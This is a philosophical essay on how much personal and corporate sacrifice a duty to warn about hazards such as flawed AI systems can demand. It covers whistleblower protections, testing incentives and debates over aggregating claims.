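In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer compares a person who can save a stranger's life without any sacrifice with a person who can do so only by losing both legs. Each has a strong *requiring reason* to save the stranger, meaning a reason that tends to make an act obligatory. The second person also has a *permitting reason*, which can stop the requiring reason from creating an obligation but does not count against the rescue itself. Saving the stranger is still the better thing to do, but the second person is not obligated to do it.

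If the rescue would crush an unwilling bystander's legs instead of the rescuer's, the reason not to crush them is a requiring reason. It can therefore make the rescue wrong, whereas injury to the rescuer's own legs could only make it optional.

The two burdens in our comparison, *c* and *k*, differ in the same way. An engineer may be permitted to keep quiet because she fears for her job, but that fear cannot make it wrong for her to speak. Speaking can be wrong because of the burden on other people, for instance if a false alarm would lead patients to stop taking a medicine they need. Adding *c* to *k*, as we did for the gas leak, is convenient but hides this difference.

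Pummer also thinks people have permitting reasons based on autonomy, which let them decide how their lives go even against their own self-interest. His example is someone who could become either a banker or a doctor. As a banker they would be better off and save more lives through donations, but they may still choose medicine. Similarly, an engineer who knows of a hazard may decline to become a full-time campaigner, however well the campaign would pay her. A single phone call to a regulator would hardly change the course of her life, so autonomy gives her little excuse for not making it.

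Pummer denies that autonomy ever permits someone to violate another person's rights. If buyers have a right to know about a defect, a company cannot defend its silence by claiming the freedom to run its business as it likes. But he thinks a large enough cost might permit someone to infringe a right, as when a person can save their own life only by rolling a boulder onto a stranger's hand. A company would need to face a comparably grave loss to excuse its silence.

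It is less clear why a loss to oneself should cancel an obligation without counting against the act. One alternative derives the permission from rights, so that people may refuse to give up their legs because their legs belong to them, whatever the size of the loss. The two accounts mostly have the same implications for legs, savings and jobs, but they can differ about money that a company has no right to.

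### When small demands add up

Warnings that each take little effort can add up to a large burden over a lifetime. Suppose a volunteer spends her evenings looking for flaws in AI systems, and each flaw takes her a weekend to document and report. If she found one serious flaw in a year, it would be hard to excuse her for keeping it to herself, but reporting fifty would take nearly every weekend she has.

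If we looked at each report separately, the fiftieth would take only a weekend, just like the first, and she would have to make it. The same reasoning would apply to every later report, and it could leave her with no free time. Pummer avoids this by considering what she gives up over her whole life. In his view, the requiring reason for the fiftieth report is as strong as the reason for the first, because the people at risk have just as much to lose. But her permitting reason has grown with the weekends she has given up and can expect to give up. He also counts the strain of constantly watching for people to help, which is familiar to someone who looks for dangers.

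Barry and Lawford-Smith, in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, describe the common view that a person who has done enough may refuse to do more. They add that people may make an exception for emergencies and catastrophic risks, at least when helping again requires no significant further sacrifice. The volunteer who has earned her free weekends should therefore probably still send a two-line email warning if she comes across instructions for a nerve agent. Whether higher stakes can also require a large further sacrifice depends on how the number of people at risk affects the duty.

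Other commitments can reduce how much she is required to sacrifice. Pummer distinguishes ties that people responsibly take on, such as club memberships, from ties they did not choose, such as those to their parents. Someone is permitted to do less for strangers because she pays a parent's medical bills, but not because she spends the money on a pickleball club. If this distinction extends to other commitments, an engineer who needs her salary to support her sick mother would have a stronger excuse for not risking it than one who needs it to pay the mortgage on a second home.

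Having already given many warnings does little to excuse a company from giving another. A company has no personal time to lose, and the hazards it has to report usually come from its own products. A manufacturer issuing its tenth recall is paying a cost of its business, and could not claim to have already done its share.

### Whose costs a company's costs are

A company also cannot suffer a bodily injury or have its career disrupted. If its losses give it a permitting reason not to warn, that reason must come from the effects on the people who would bear them, such as shareholders, employees and customers.

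Rulli and Millum argue that institutions differ from individuals in two relevant ways. First, an institution can spread the burden of a rescue so that nobody suffers a large uncompensated loss. Taxpayers jointly fund a fire service and pay firefighters for the risks they run, and a public scheme could reimburse the man who gave up his sports car. Second, an institution has obligations to all its members, so at some point it would be unfair to spend a great deal on saving one person when the money could provide smaller benefits to many others. Rulli and Millum therefore limit an institution's duty to cost-effective rescues, and they think fairness to members justifies such a limit better than an individual's self-interest would.

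They mean mainly government institutions, and one of their two points applies better to companies than the other. Companies can spread burdens by buying insurance, borrowing, and dividing losses among thousands of shareholders, many of whom hold only a small part of their savings in any one firm.

The argument from fairness is harder to apply to warnings. If a health service spends too much on one patient, other sick people go without treatment that they had a claim to. A company that conceals a danger is usually protecting its returns, and shareholders have no claim to returns that depend on exposing strangers to a danger the company made. Employees who would lose their jobs have a better complaint, because many of them had nothing to do with the hazard. Their complaint gives the company a strong reason to pay them generous severance, but only a weak reason to leave the public uninformed.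 Customers are often among the people in danger, so fairness to them favours the warning.

A small company may be different. If two sisters have put all their savings into a firm they own, and a recall would bankrupt it, a loss to the firm is nearly the same as a loss to them. They may still have to warn people, since their product is the danger, but they have a stronger excuse for not warning than a diversified fund does.

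### Lost sales, rivals and lawsuits

The most obvious cost of warning about an AI system is lost sales. Losing them can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and a company may argue that the revenue also pays for its safety research. But some of the customers who leave would never have bought the system if they had known about the danger, so the company profited from those sales only because the customers didn't know.

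Suppose that 10,000 firms pay for an AI system and the company selling it discovers a serious flaw. If the company explains the flaw accurately, it will lose 5,000 of these customers. Of those, 4,000 will leave because they reasonably decide that the system is not worth having, and 1,000 because they misunderstand the warning and overestimate the danger.

It would be odd to let the company count the loss of the first 4,000 customers as a cost of warning. A dealer who has turned back the mileage on a used car cannot object that honesty would cost him the sale. The company is more innocent than the dealer, because it did not know of the flaw when it signed the contracts, and perhaps it may keep what it earned before the discovery. But the issue is whether it may keep charging those customers now that it knows. On a view that bases permissions on rights, losing their money does not excuse silence,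 because the company has no right to money that people would refuse to pay if they knew the truth. On Pummer's view, the loss is still a loss to somebody, so his view needs the further claim that losing an unfair advantage gives little or no permission to stay silent. Losing the other 1,000 customers is a real cost of warning, though a clear and careful statement might reduce it.

A consequentialist might count every cost of a warning, since a laid-off programmer suffers just as much whether the company's lost profits were fair or unfair. But a consequentialist must also count the gain to customers, who save the money the company loses.

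If a warning sends customers to a competitor, the company's lost sales already include them, so adding the competitor's gain would count the same money twice, even though the company may worry more about that gain than about its own losses. The competitor's success is not in itself bad for anyone else, but it matters to other people if the competitor is more careless and the warning therefore puts a more dangerous system into wider use. That would be a harm to the public rather than a cost to the warner, and a company that relies on it needs evidence that its rival is more dangerous.

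Some costs of legal exposure should count and others should not. If a flaw has already injured people, a warning may prompt them to sue. The company would then have to pay compensation that it probably owed them anyway, so this cost does not excuse silence. Delay can increase what the company owes, because a company that concealed a flaw for a year will also face claims for the concealment. Barry and Øverland (2014) argue in *The Implications of Failing to Assist* that someone who fails to help a person at one time may later have to bear a significantly greater cost to help that same person. If they are right, a company that keeps quiet until warning would ruin it cannot use that ruin as an excuse for not warning.

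Warning can create other legal risks. A company may face a defamation claim if its warning about a competitor's system is wrong, or a contract claim if it reveals a customer's data. These costs count, though a company can often reduce them by choosing its words and audience carefully.

AI companies have also said that competition law makes cooperating on safety risky, and an American lawsuit illustrates this risk. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying subscribers to AI services sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow their development of AI. On that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk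 of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among rivals to slow progress deprives subscribers of some of what they pay for, and they want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work.

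The suit gives companies a reason to be careful about joint promises to slow down, but almost no reason to keep quiet about a hazard. The plaintiffs complain about an agreement between competitors, and a company can publish its own test results without one. Fortune also reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. Antitrust law would therefore be a weak reason for a company not to tell the government about a danger.

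### What employees stand to lose

The case for counting an employee's losses is much stronger, because she cannot spread them among other people. Someone who reports a danger against her employer's wishes may lose her salary, her shares and her prospects in an industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose them all. After Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It removed the clause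 from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share any of it. They said confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

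Even the signatures suggest what employees feared. Four of the thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company who signed by name.

People who would lose too much by giving a warning can still try to reduce that loss for others who come later. Hilton and colleagues asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or use critics' shares to punish them. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, provided that employees protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that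 once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Similarly, Rulli and Millum recommend that medical researchers who cannot afford to fly a patient abroad for heart surgery press for institutions that would make such rescues affordable.

A warning may lower the price of an employee's shares by revealing what they are really worth. That loss does not count as a cost, because the inflated price was a wrongful gain, and she has no more right to it than the company has to uninformed customers. If the company would confiscate shares she has earned to punish her for speaking, she may count that loss, since she would bear it even though the company would be wrong to impose it. If the threat keeps her silent, the company may not cite her silence as evidence that the danger was small.

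Only losses that the warning causes should count. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic, quit in alarm that September and warned about the technology in posts that 100 million people saw. If a researcher in that position would have resigned even without giving a warning, the lost salary is a cost of leaving, and only other losses that follow from the warning should count, such as job offers that never come.

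California has since reduced some of these risks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to prevent certain employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The developer need not have broken any law, so the act partly addresses the complaint that whistleblower laws cover only illegality. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

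The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not a programmer elsewhere in the company who sees an alarming result. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or the public. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways. It also can't stop other companies from quietly deciding not to hire someone who has reported a risk. A covered employee has a much weaker excuse for not telling the attorney general than she had in 2024, but her reasons for not going to the press have hardly changed.

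### One warning with two prices

Suppose an AI company sells a system that advises patients on how much of their medicine to take, and one of its engineers finds signs that it sometimes recommends a fatal dose. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the flaw is real and will kill 20 people without a warning, and a warning would prevent half of those deaths. Warning would therefore save an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 life. It would also lead some patients to stop using the system unnecessarily and make mistakes of their own, so we set *k* at 0.05 lives.

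If the company issues the warning, it will lose $5 million. Of this, $4 million is profit from customers who would leave once they understood the flaw, and we don't count it because it is a wrongful gain. The remaining $1 million comes from customers who overreact and from the expense of contacting everyone. The company has 20,000 equal shareholders, so each loses $50. If each would accept a 1 in 200,000 risk of death to avoid losing $50, their combined loss is equivalent to 0.1 lives.

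If the company refuses to warn and the engineer does it herself, she will lose her job and her shares. Together they are also worth $1 million to her, which is almost everything she has. At the same exchange rate, her loss is again equivalent to 0.1 lives.

| | The company warns | The engineer warns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | 1 life | 1 life |
| Cost to others (*k*) | 0.05 lives | 0.05 lives |
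| Cost to the warner (*c*) | 0.1 lives | 0.1 lives |
| Largest loss to any one person | $50 | $1 million |

A consequentialist who goes by these totals would say that both should warn, since 1 is much more than 0.15. Adding back the $4 million raises the company's *c* only to 0.5 lives, so the answer stays the same. The totals probably understate the engineer's burden, because losing nearly everything is more than 20,000 times as bad as losing $50. But her loss would have to be more than nine times as bad as we have assumed before a consequentialist would say she should keep quiet.

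The last row matters more for anyone who accepts a limit on personal sacrifice. No shareholder loses enough to excuse the company, so it would only be doing its duty by warning, even if that duty were just one of easy rescue. The engineer would bear far more than a moderate cost, so Barry and Øverland would presumably excuse her, as would Beauchamp and Childress. In Pummer's terms, she has a strong requiring reason to warn and a permitting reason that may well defeat it. It would be admirable of her to warn anyway.

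SB 53 would not protect her, because the act does not treat a dosing error that may kill 20 people as a catastrophic risk. Suppose a broader law covered her and reduced her chance of losing everything from near certainty to 1 in 20. Her expected loss would fall to $50,000, which is much closer to moderate, so she would lose most of her excuse for staying silent.

### The incentive not to look

If knowing about a hazard brings a burdensome duty, people may prefer not to know. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, used a similar argument to defend the common-law rule that strangers need not rescue each other. They treated liability for failing to rescue as a tax on any activity that brings people into contact with someone in danger. Some potential rescuers will avoid the tax by going elsewhere, as a strong swimmer might avoid a beach where he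 could be sued for not saving someone. Those who remain are then more likely to have to act, so even generous people may start to leave.

The chance that someone in danger is saved is the chance that a potential rescuer finds them, multiplied by the chance that the rescuer then helps. Liability makes a rescuer more likely to help, but may make it less likely that one is there. Suppose that without liability a drowning swimmer has a 60 per cent chance that someone capable is nearby, and that half of such people would help. The swimmer's chance of rescue is 30 per cent. If liability makes 90 per cent of them help but reduces the chance that anyone is nearby to 30 per cent, the chance of rescue falls to 27 per cent. If the chance that anyone is nearby falls only to 40 per cent, the chance of rescue rises to 36 per cent. Landes and Posner admitted that we cannot determine from theory alone which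 effect is larger.

With warnings, the easiest way to avoid the tax is not to test. Suppose a company can test its system for $1 million, and must issue a warning that will cost it $20 million if it finds a dangerous flaw. The expected cost of testing is $2 million if the chance of finding a flaw is 1 in 20, and $11 million if the chance is 1 in 2. A duty that binds only those who know of a danger therefore discourages testing most when the company has most reason to suspect one. An employee might likewise leave a colleague's report unopened to avoid a duty to warn.

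Landes and Posner themselves supplied several of the replies. They noted that the tax is small where rescue is easy, so a duty limited to easy rescues should drive few people away. They also thought that efficiency might justify imposing a duty on someone who caused the emergency, even without fault, because courts can identify that person easily and are less likely to hold the wrong bystander responsible. And they suggested that the law can require drivers to help people injured in an accident because driving has few good substitutes and hardly anyone will give it up to escape the duty. A frontier AI company made the system it would have to warn about, and it cannot stop building AI systems without giving up its business.

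It could still build them and test them less. The natural remedy is to hold companies responsible for what they should have known, as the court in *Tarasoff* did with therapists who should have recognised a danger by professional standards. Suppose the company in the example has an even chance of having a flawed system, and would owe $40 million in damages for a flaw it should have found. Under this rule, leaving the system untested has an expected cost of $20 million, compared with $11 million for testing it and issuing any warning needed. The remedy works only if courts can tell what a competent company would have tested for, which is difficult when there is no agreement yet on the right tests.

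The argument is also about incentives, and does not show that ignorance is blameless. A person who smells gas and decides not to investigate because she might have to wake the neighbours has already failed them. But she has failed them only because the smell gave her a reason to suspect a leak. No one can be to blame for every hazard they might have discovered.

Landes and Posner's worry seems strongest for outsiders, such as a volunteer who looks for flaws at weekends. She did not create the hazards, nobody pays her to find them, and she could easily take up another hobby. If she risked a lawsuit for each flaw she noticed but did not report in time, she would probably stop looking, and the public would lose every warning she might have given.

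## How the number of people at risk changes what is owed

The flaw in the medicine system would have killed 20 people, and on many views an engineer who would lose nearly everything by reporting it would be allowed to keep quiet. That is much harder to believe if the flaw would kill 20,000 people, or everyone alive. To isolate the effect of numbers, suppose that the harm is certain if nobody speaks and that a warning would avert all of it, so *p* and *e* are both 1 and the warning saves *N* lives. A larger *N* might then justify larger losses to other people, such as customers who rely on the product, and might also oblige the warner to give up more herself.

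### Whether losses add up

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that numbers matter in themselves. He imagined having a drug that six people need to live. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people say that he ought to save the five unless he has some special reason to favour David. Taurek replied that he might well give David the whole supply if he knew and liked him, and that many of the same people would allow it. He argued that if the five deaths were bad enough to create a duty, merely liking David should not cancel it. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance.

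He also thought that nobody suffers the total of several people's losses. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he wrote about a crowd of people with minor headaches, whose discomfort does not add up to a migraine for any of them.

A person's claim is what they can demand of someone able to help them, and it is stronger the more they stand to lose. Taurek's view is an extreme form of *no aggregation*. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) describes the more usual form, on which a rescuer must meet the strongest single claim, however many weaker claims compete with it.

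Under *full aggregation*, by contrast, enough small claims can outweigh any large one. T. M. Scanlon devised the best-known case against this view. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him very painful shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. If full aggregation is true and enough people are watching, the rescuers should leave Jones in agony until the match ends. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people are watching, and most readers agree.

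But few people would save one stranger's life if it meant leaving a million others paralysed. *Partial aggregation* is an attempt to respect both reactions by adding up claims only when they are close enough in strength. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) gave the view its standard form.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and two claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy both.
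2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing against it.
4. The rescuer adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stranger's life. It counts if someone who had that claim, and who cared about themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly protect themselves and let the stranger die. A person may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than to save a stranger, but may not do the same to avoid a headache. On this test, enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no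 number of headaches can.

The test uses the limits on personal sacrifice to determine which losses can be added together and weighed against a life. If a loss is too small to excuse one person from saving a stranger's life, it cannot count against that life, even if a million people would each suffer it.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and members of a European philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent held the partial aggregation view that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent thought that no number of either could, and only 4 per cent thought that enough of either could. Voorhoeve concedes that the sample is not representative even of philosophers, since people interested in aggregation were probably more likely to reply.

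### Horton's objection

Partial aggregation faces a problem when claims of several strengths are mixed together. Joe Horton has argued that every such view faces a "fatal dilemma", which Hart illustrates in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* with two hospital wards, only one of which the directors can treat. Ward A holds one dying man, and Ward B holds a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The directors choose Ward A because the loss of a finger is irrelevant when a life is at stake. Porters then bring a hundred people facing paraplegia into Ward A and five people facing the loss of a limb into Ward B.

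The case for Ward A is now far stronger than before, and the directors should obviously stick with it. But if five limbs outweigh one life, some versions of partial aggregation set Ward B's limbs against Ward A's dying man. That leaves Ward B's thousand fingers to outweigh Ward A's hundred cases of paraplegia, so the directors must switch to Ward B. Other versions avoid this result, but they can favour one group over a second, and a third over a fourth, yet favour the second and fourth together over the first and third together.

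Hart agrees that switching wards would be absurd, and avoids that result by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The hundred cases of paraplegia then outweigh the five lost limbs, the dying man's claim still stands, and Ward A should be saved. Hart shows that no version of partial aggregation can avoid the reversal, but thinks we can accept it because claims affect one another's relevance, much as a football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together.

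Horton (2020) makes a further argument in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. Suppose you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a tiny chance that somebody else will die. Surely you may, since people drive to the chemist for aspirin even though driving occasionally kills someone. Now suppose you do this for so many strangers in turn that the tiny chances add up to one certain death. Partial aggregation forbids curing all the headaches at once if one person would die as a result, but it seems to allow every step of a process that ends the same way.

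Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that this argument relies on principles that extend a verdict on single choices to a whole series of them, and that such principles fail in other cases. For example, nobody has to give up a minute fraction of a cent so that one stranger gains a dollar, but one ought to give up a dollar if that would bring a dollar each to an astronomical number of strangers. A person who refuses every small gift therefore does nothing wrong in any single choice, yet ends up with an outcome that would be wrong to choose all at once. Wu concludes that we must judge such cases either one choice at a time or as a whole plan, and that partial aggregation can survive if we don't do both.

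Wu does not settle whether to judge each decision separately or the whole plan, but for a company the whole plan seems the better choice. A company that considers each flaw separately may decide thousands of times that a death is too unlikely to justify bothering people with a notice, and those decisions may together kill several people. The company knows in advance that it will face these decisions, so it has little reason to object if we judge it by its policy.

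### Many small losses against lives

A company's warning usually burdens many people a little, whereas each person at risk may lose their life. In the medicine example, 20,000 shareholders lost $50 each. The view that rejects all aggregation of claims favours the warning, because the people who would die have the strongest claims. Partial aggregation also favours it. No one may let a stranger die to save $50, so the shareholders' claims are irrelevant however many shareholders there are.

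So under these views, a company must warn people in some cases where full aggregation would let it stay silent. We treated a $50 loss as equivalent to 1/200,000 of a life. At that rate, full aggregation would let a company stay silent about a flaw that will kill one person if a warning would cost more than 200,000 people $50 each.

Suppose a warning would save 100 lives but could place any of three burdens on other people. If, for illustration, we count a case of paraplegia as a tenth of a death, each burden is equivalent to 200 deaths.

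| What the warning costs other people | Full aggregation | Partial aggregation | No aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million customers lose $50 each | Stay silent | Warn | Warn |
| 2,000 patients become paraplegic | Stay silent | Stay silent | Warn |
| 200 patients die | Stay silent | Stay silent | The numbers do not decide |

The last two rows might arise if a drug manufacturer uses the faulty system to check batches of a medicine, and a public warning would lead the regulator to halt production for a month. If patients need the medicine to live, each of them has as strong a claim as each person the flaw would kill. Under partial aggregation, as under full aggregation, the company would then compare the numbers. Taurek would toss a coin. In practice, the company should first look for a way to avoid the choice, for instance by warning the people in danger while helping the manufacturer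 check its batches by hand.

The first row may be the hardest to accept, because $2 billion is a great deal to spend on saving 100 people, and partial aggregation would require it even to save one. Daniel Hausman objects that Voorhoeve's view conflicts with current practice and with our moral sentiments. Voorhoeve disagrees, but the objection has some force here, because health services do treat minor ailments with money that could have gone towards saving lives. The view seems too strict about small hazards with very widespread costs, unless some of the $2 billion would have saved lives if the customers had kept it, or $50 is a serious loss to the poorest of them. This dispute makes little difference for the large hazards that most worry people about AI, because with the same 40 million customers, full aggregation also favours warning once more than 200 lives are at stake.

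None of these theories yet settles what the engineer must sacrifice. Her career is a weaker claim than a single life, so a third party who could save only one of them should save the life, but it does not follow that she must give up her career to do so. Taurek denied that a third party could have a duty to save the life if she had none. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) reconstructs Taurek's argument as follows. A man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, so it cannot be true that we ought to save the stranger's life rather than the man's arm. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the man could explain why only we have the duty, and an obvious one is that the arm is his. If that is right, the engineer can be permitted to put her career first even though nobody else is, and we still need to know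 whether that permission weakens as *N* grows.

### When the stakes are very high

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that permissions of this kind do give way. They aim to show that the effects of our actions on the far future largely determine what we ought to do, even if consequentialism is false.

The first premise is the stakes-sensitivity principle. It holds that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose a near-best option if no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The stakes are the amount of good or bad that depends on the choice. The second premise is that the most important decisions people face today, such as how to give to charity and which career to choose, meet all three conditions. Together, these premises imply that people ought to choose near-best options in those decisions. Greaves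 and MacAskill argue separately that the near-best options are those that do most for the far future.

They present the principle as modest, since it allows that torture might be wrong whatever the stakes and that a parent might always be free to save their own child. In support, they mention Kant's view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people reject because it takes no account of the stakes. They also suggest that in wartime people lose some ordinary freedoms, including the freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid significant risks to their lives. For the second premise, they argue that few people in rich countries would have to make extreme sacrifices to do much more for the future. There may be a cap on the total sacrifice that morality can require, but they doubt that most of us are anywhere near it.

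How much a warner must sacrifice under the principle depends on what "comparatively minor" means. Losing a career is minor compared with the deaths of 8 billion people, but so is losing both legs. If the loss only has to be minor relative to the stakes, hardly any personal loss excuses silence about a danger to everyone, and the principle is very demanding. If the loss must be fairly minor in itself, the principle adds little to a duty of easy rescue. The wartime examples point to the more demanding reading, since a significant risk of death is not minor in itself.

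Unruh rejects the principle in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. She argues that beneficence is a limited duty. We must help others often enough, but we have no general duty to do what is best for them, even when it would not require a great sacrifice. On this view, the duty itself leaves us free to choose whom to help, so this freedom does not have to be justified by how much we would sacrifice.

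The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies with a rescue that requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and your finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing and explain that you are committed to promoting music. If a second button would support the arts and you could press only one, some people might let you choose the arts over saving one life. But nobody decent would choose the arts over preventing a genocide.

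Unruh might answer that the first case is an easy rescue, which people who think beneficence is limited can require on other grounds. The case with two buttons is harder for her, because it suggests that our freedom to choose among good causes shrinks as more lives depend on the choice. In any case, that freedom is of little use to someone who knows of a deadly hazard and could report it in an email, because she can do that and still support the arts.

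Heikkinen objects that the principle assumes full aggregation, since it lets any number of tiny claims add up to overwhelming stakes. Suppose we could ensure that no one in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail, but only by leaving one person to die. With enough nails, the principle would require us to let the person die, which anyone who accepts partial or no aggregation will deny. Heikkinen notes that this differs from the cases that make the principle attractive, such as lying to a murderer to save ten people, where each of the ten has a much stronger claim than the murderer.

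Greaves and MacAskill had replied that rejecting aggregation would rule out some duties that people clearly have. A Briton who fought in the Second World War gave any other particular person only a tiny expected benefit, as does someone who votes, yet they think that in at least some such cases there is clearly a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that partial aggregation still gives small benefits some weight. It gives people a reason to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

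Heikkinen's answer seems right, but it does little to excuse someone who could warn others and stays silent. The people she could warn could die, so their claims are as strong as claims usually get. The stakes-sensitivity principle would still apply to her even if we limited it to claims that are relevant to one another.

### How much more a warner must bear

Suppose that a warner must give up as much as $5,000 to save one person. We invented this figure to compare three ways the required sacrifice might depend on *N*. It might grow in proportion to *N*, grow in proportion up to a ceiling that we set at $500,000 (half of everything our engineer has), or stay at $5,000.

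| People at risk | In proportion | Up to a ceiling | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 billion | $40 trillion | $500,000 | $5,000 |

The last column fits the view of Taurek, who thought that if David owned the drug, he could keep it for himself even though five others would die. On his view, nobody's claim gets stronger because other people are also in danger. It is hard to take seriously the implication that someone who was safe could let every other person on Earth die because warning them would lose her $6,000.

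If the sacrifice grows in proportion, the engineer must give up her last dollar once 200 people are in danger. People who hold this view must then decide whether she should also go to prison, or die, for a larger number. Some will accept that she should, because we admire soldiers who die for fewer people. The view is still less demanding than Singer's strong principle when only one life is at stake.

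A ceiling is more appealing, and Wu gives a case that seems to support it. In Wu's case, you can spare any number of people an hour of great pain each, but only by suffering great pain for many decades yourself. Intuitively, you may refuse however many people there are. But each of them stands to lose far less than you do, so partial aggregation may explain the case without a ceiling. The intuition is much weaker when each of the others would die, and few people would defend someone who let a million people die to keep a leg.

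If lives are at stake, the required sacrifice probably rises with the number of people at risk, though less than proportionally. If there is a limit to that sacrifice, it is probably higher than the loss of a career. An engineer who could be excused for keeping quiet about 20 deaths could not be excused for keeping quiet about a million. We have no comparable way to decide about 500, and people who agree about 20 and a million will disagree about numbers in between. The cases philosophers use are too far from that middle range to help them.

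A limit on how much each person must sacrifice for others gives a large company almost no excuse for not warning people, because a warning could bankrupt the company before any ordinary shareholder came close to that limit. Employees would suffer more than shareholders, but a million deaths would outweigh the loss of every job at any company.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

If a danger could end humanity, *N* might also include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. In a cautious estimate, Greaves and MacAskill assume that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives in each of 10,000 centuries. That makes 100 trillion future lives, or 12,500 for each person now alive. They estimate 10<sup>45</sup> future lives if digital minds spread across the Milky Way.

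If there is a limit to how much a warner must sacrifice, the 8 billion people alive today are enough to reach it, and adding trillions of future people cannot oblige her to give up more. Future people matter more when we compare dangers. Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because the survivors of the lesser war could have descendants for millions of years. A company that can investigate only one of two hazards might have to decide whether it agrees with Parfit.

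Future people may also have weaker claims. Heikkinen thinks it plausible that being brought into existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does, and many philosophers deny that it is a benefit at all. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism, the kind of theory Scanlon defends, is largely incompatible with giving priority to the far future. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* uses the non-identity problem to challenge the stakes argument. Our choices affect who will be born, so the people who live after a bad choice often cannot complain that it made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also undermine society's duty to fight climate change, because most of the damage will fall on people whose identities depend on what we do about it.

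Even if future lives count fully, there may be far fewer of them to save than these estimates suggest. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger should, for that very reason, usually place *less* value on averting any one danger. His simplest model assumes that each century of human life has the same value *v*, and that the risk *r* of extinction is the same in every century. The expected value of humanity's survival, counting this century, is then

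v × (1 − r) / r.

Suppose a warning averts something that would certainly have killed everyone, but leaves a risk *r* of extinction per century from other causes. If *r* is 20 per cent, humanity's expected future is only four centuries. With 10 billion lives in a century, the warning preserves an expected 40 billion lives, which is five times the present population and far less than 12,500 times. If *r* were 0.1 per cent, the warning would preserve about 10 trillion.

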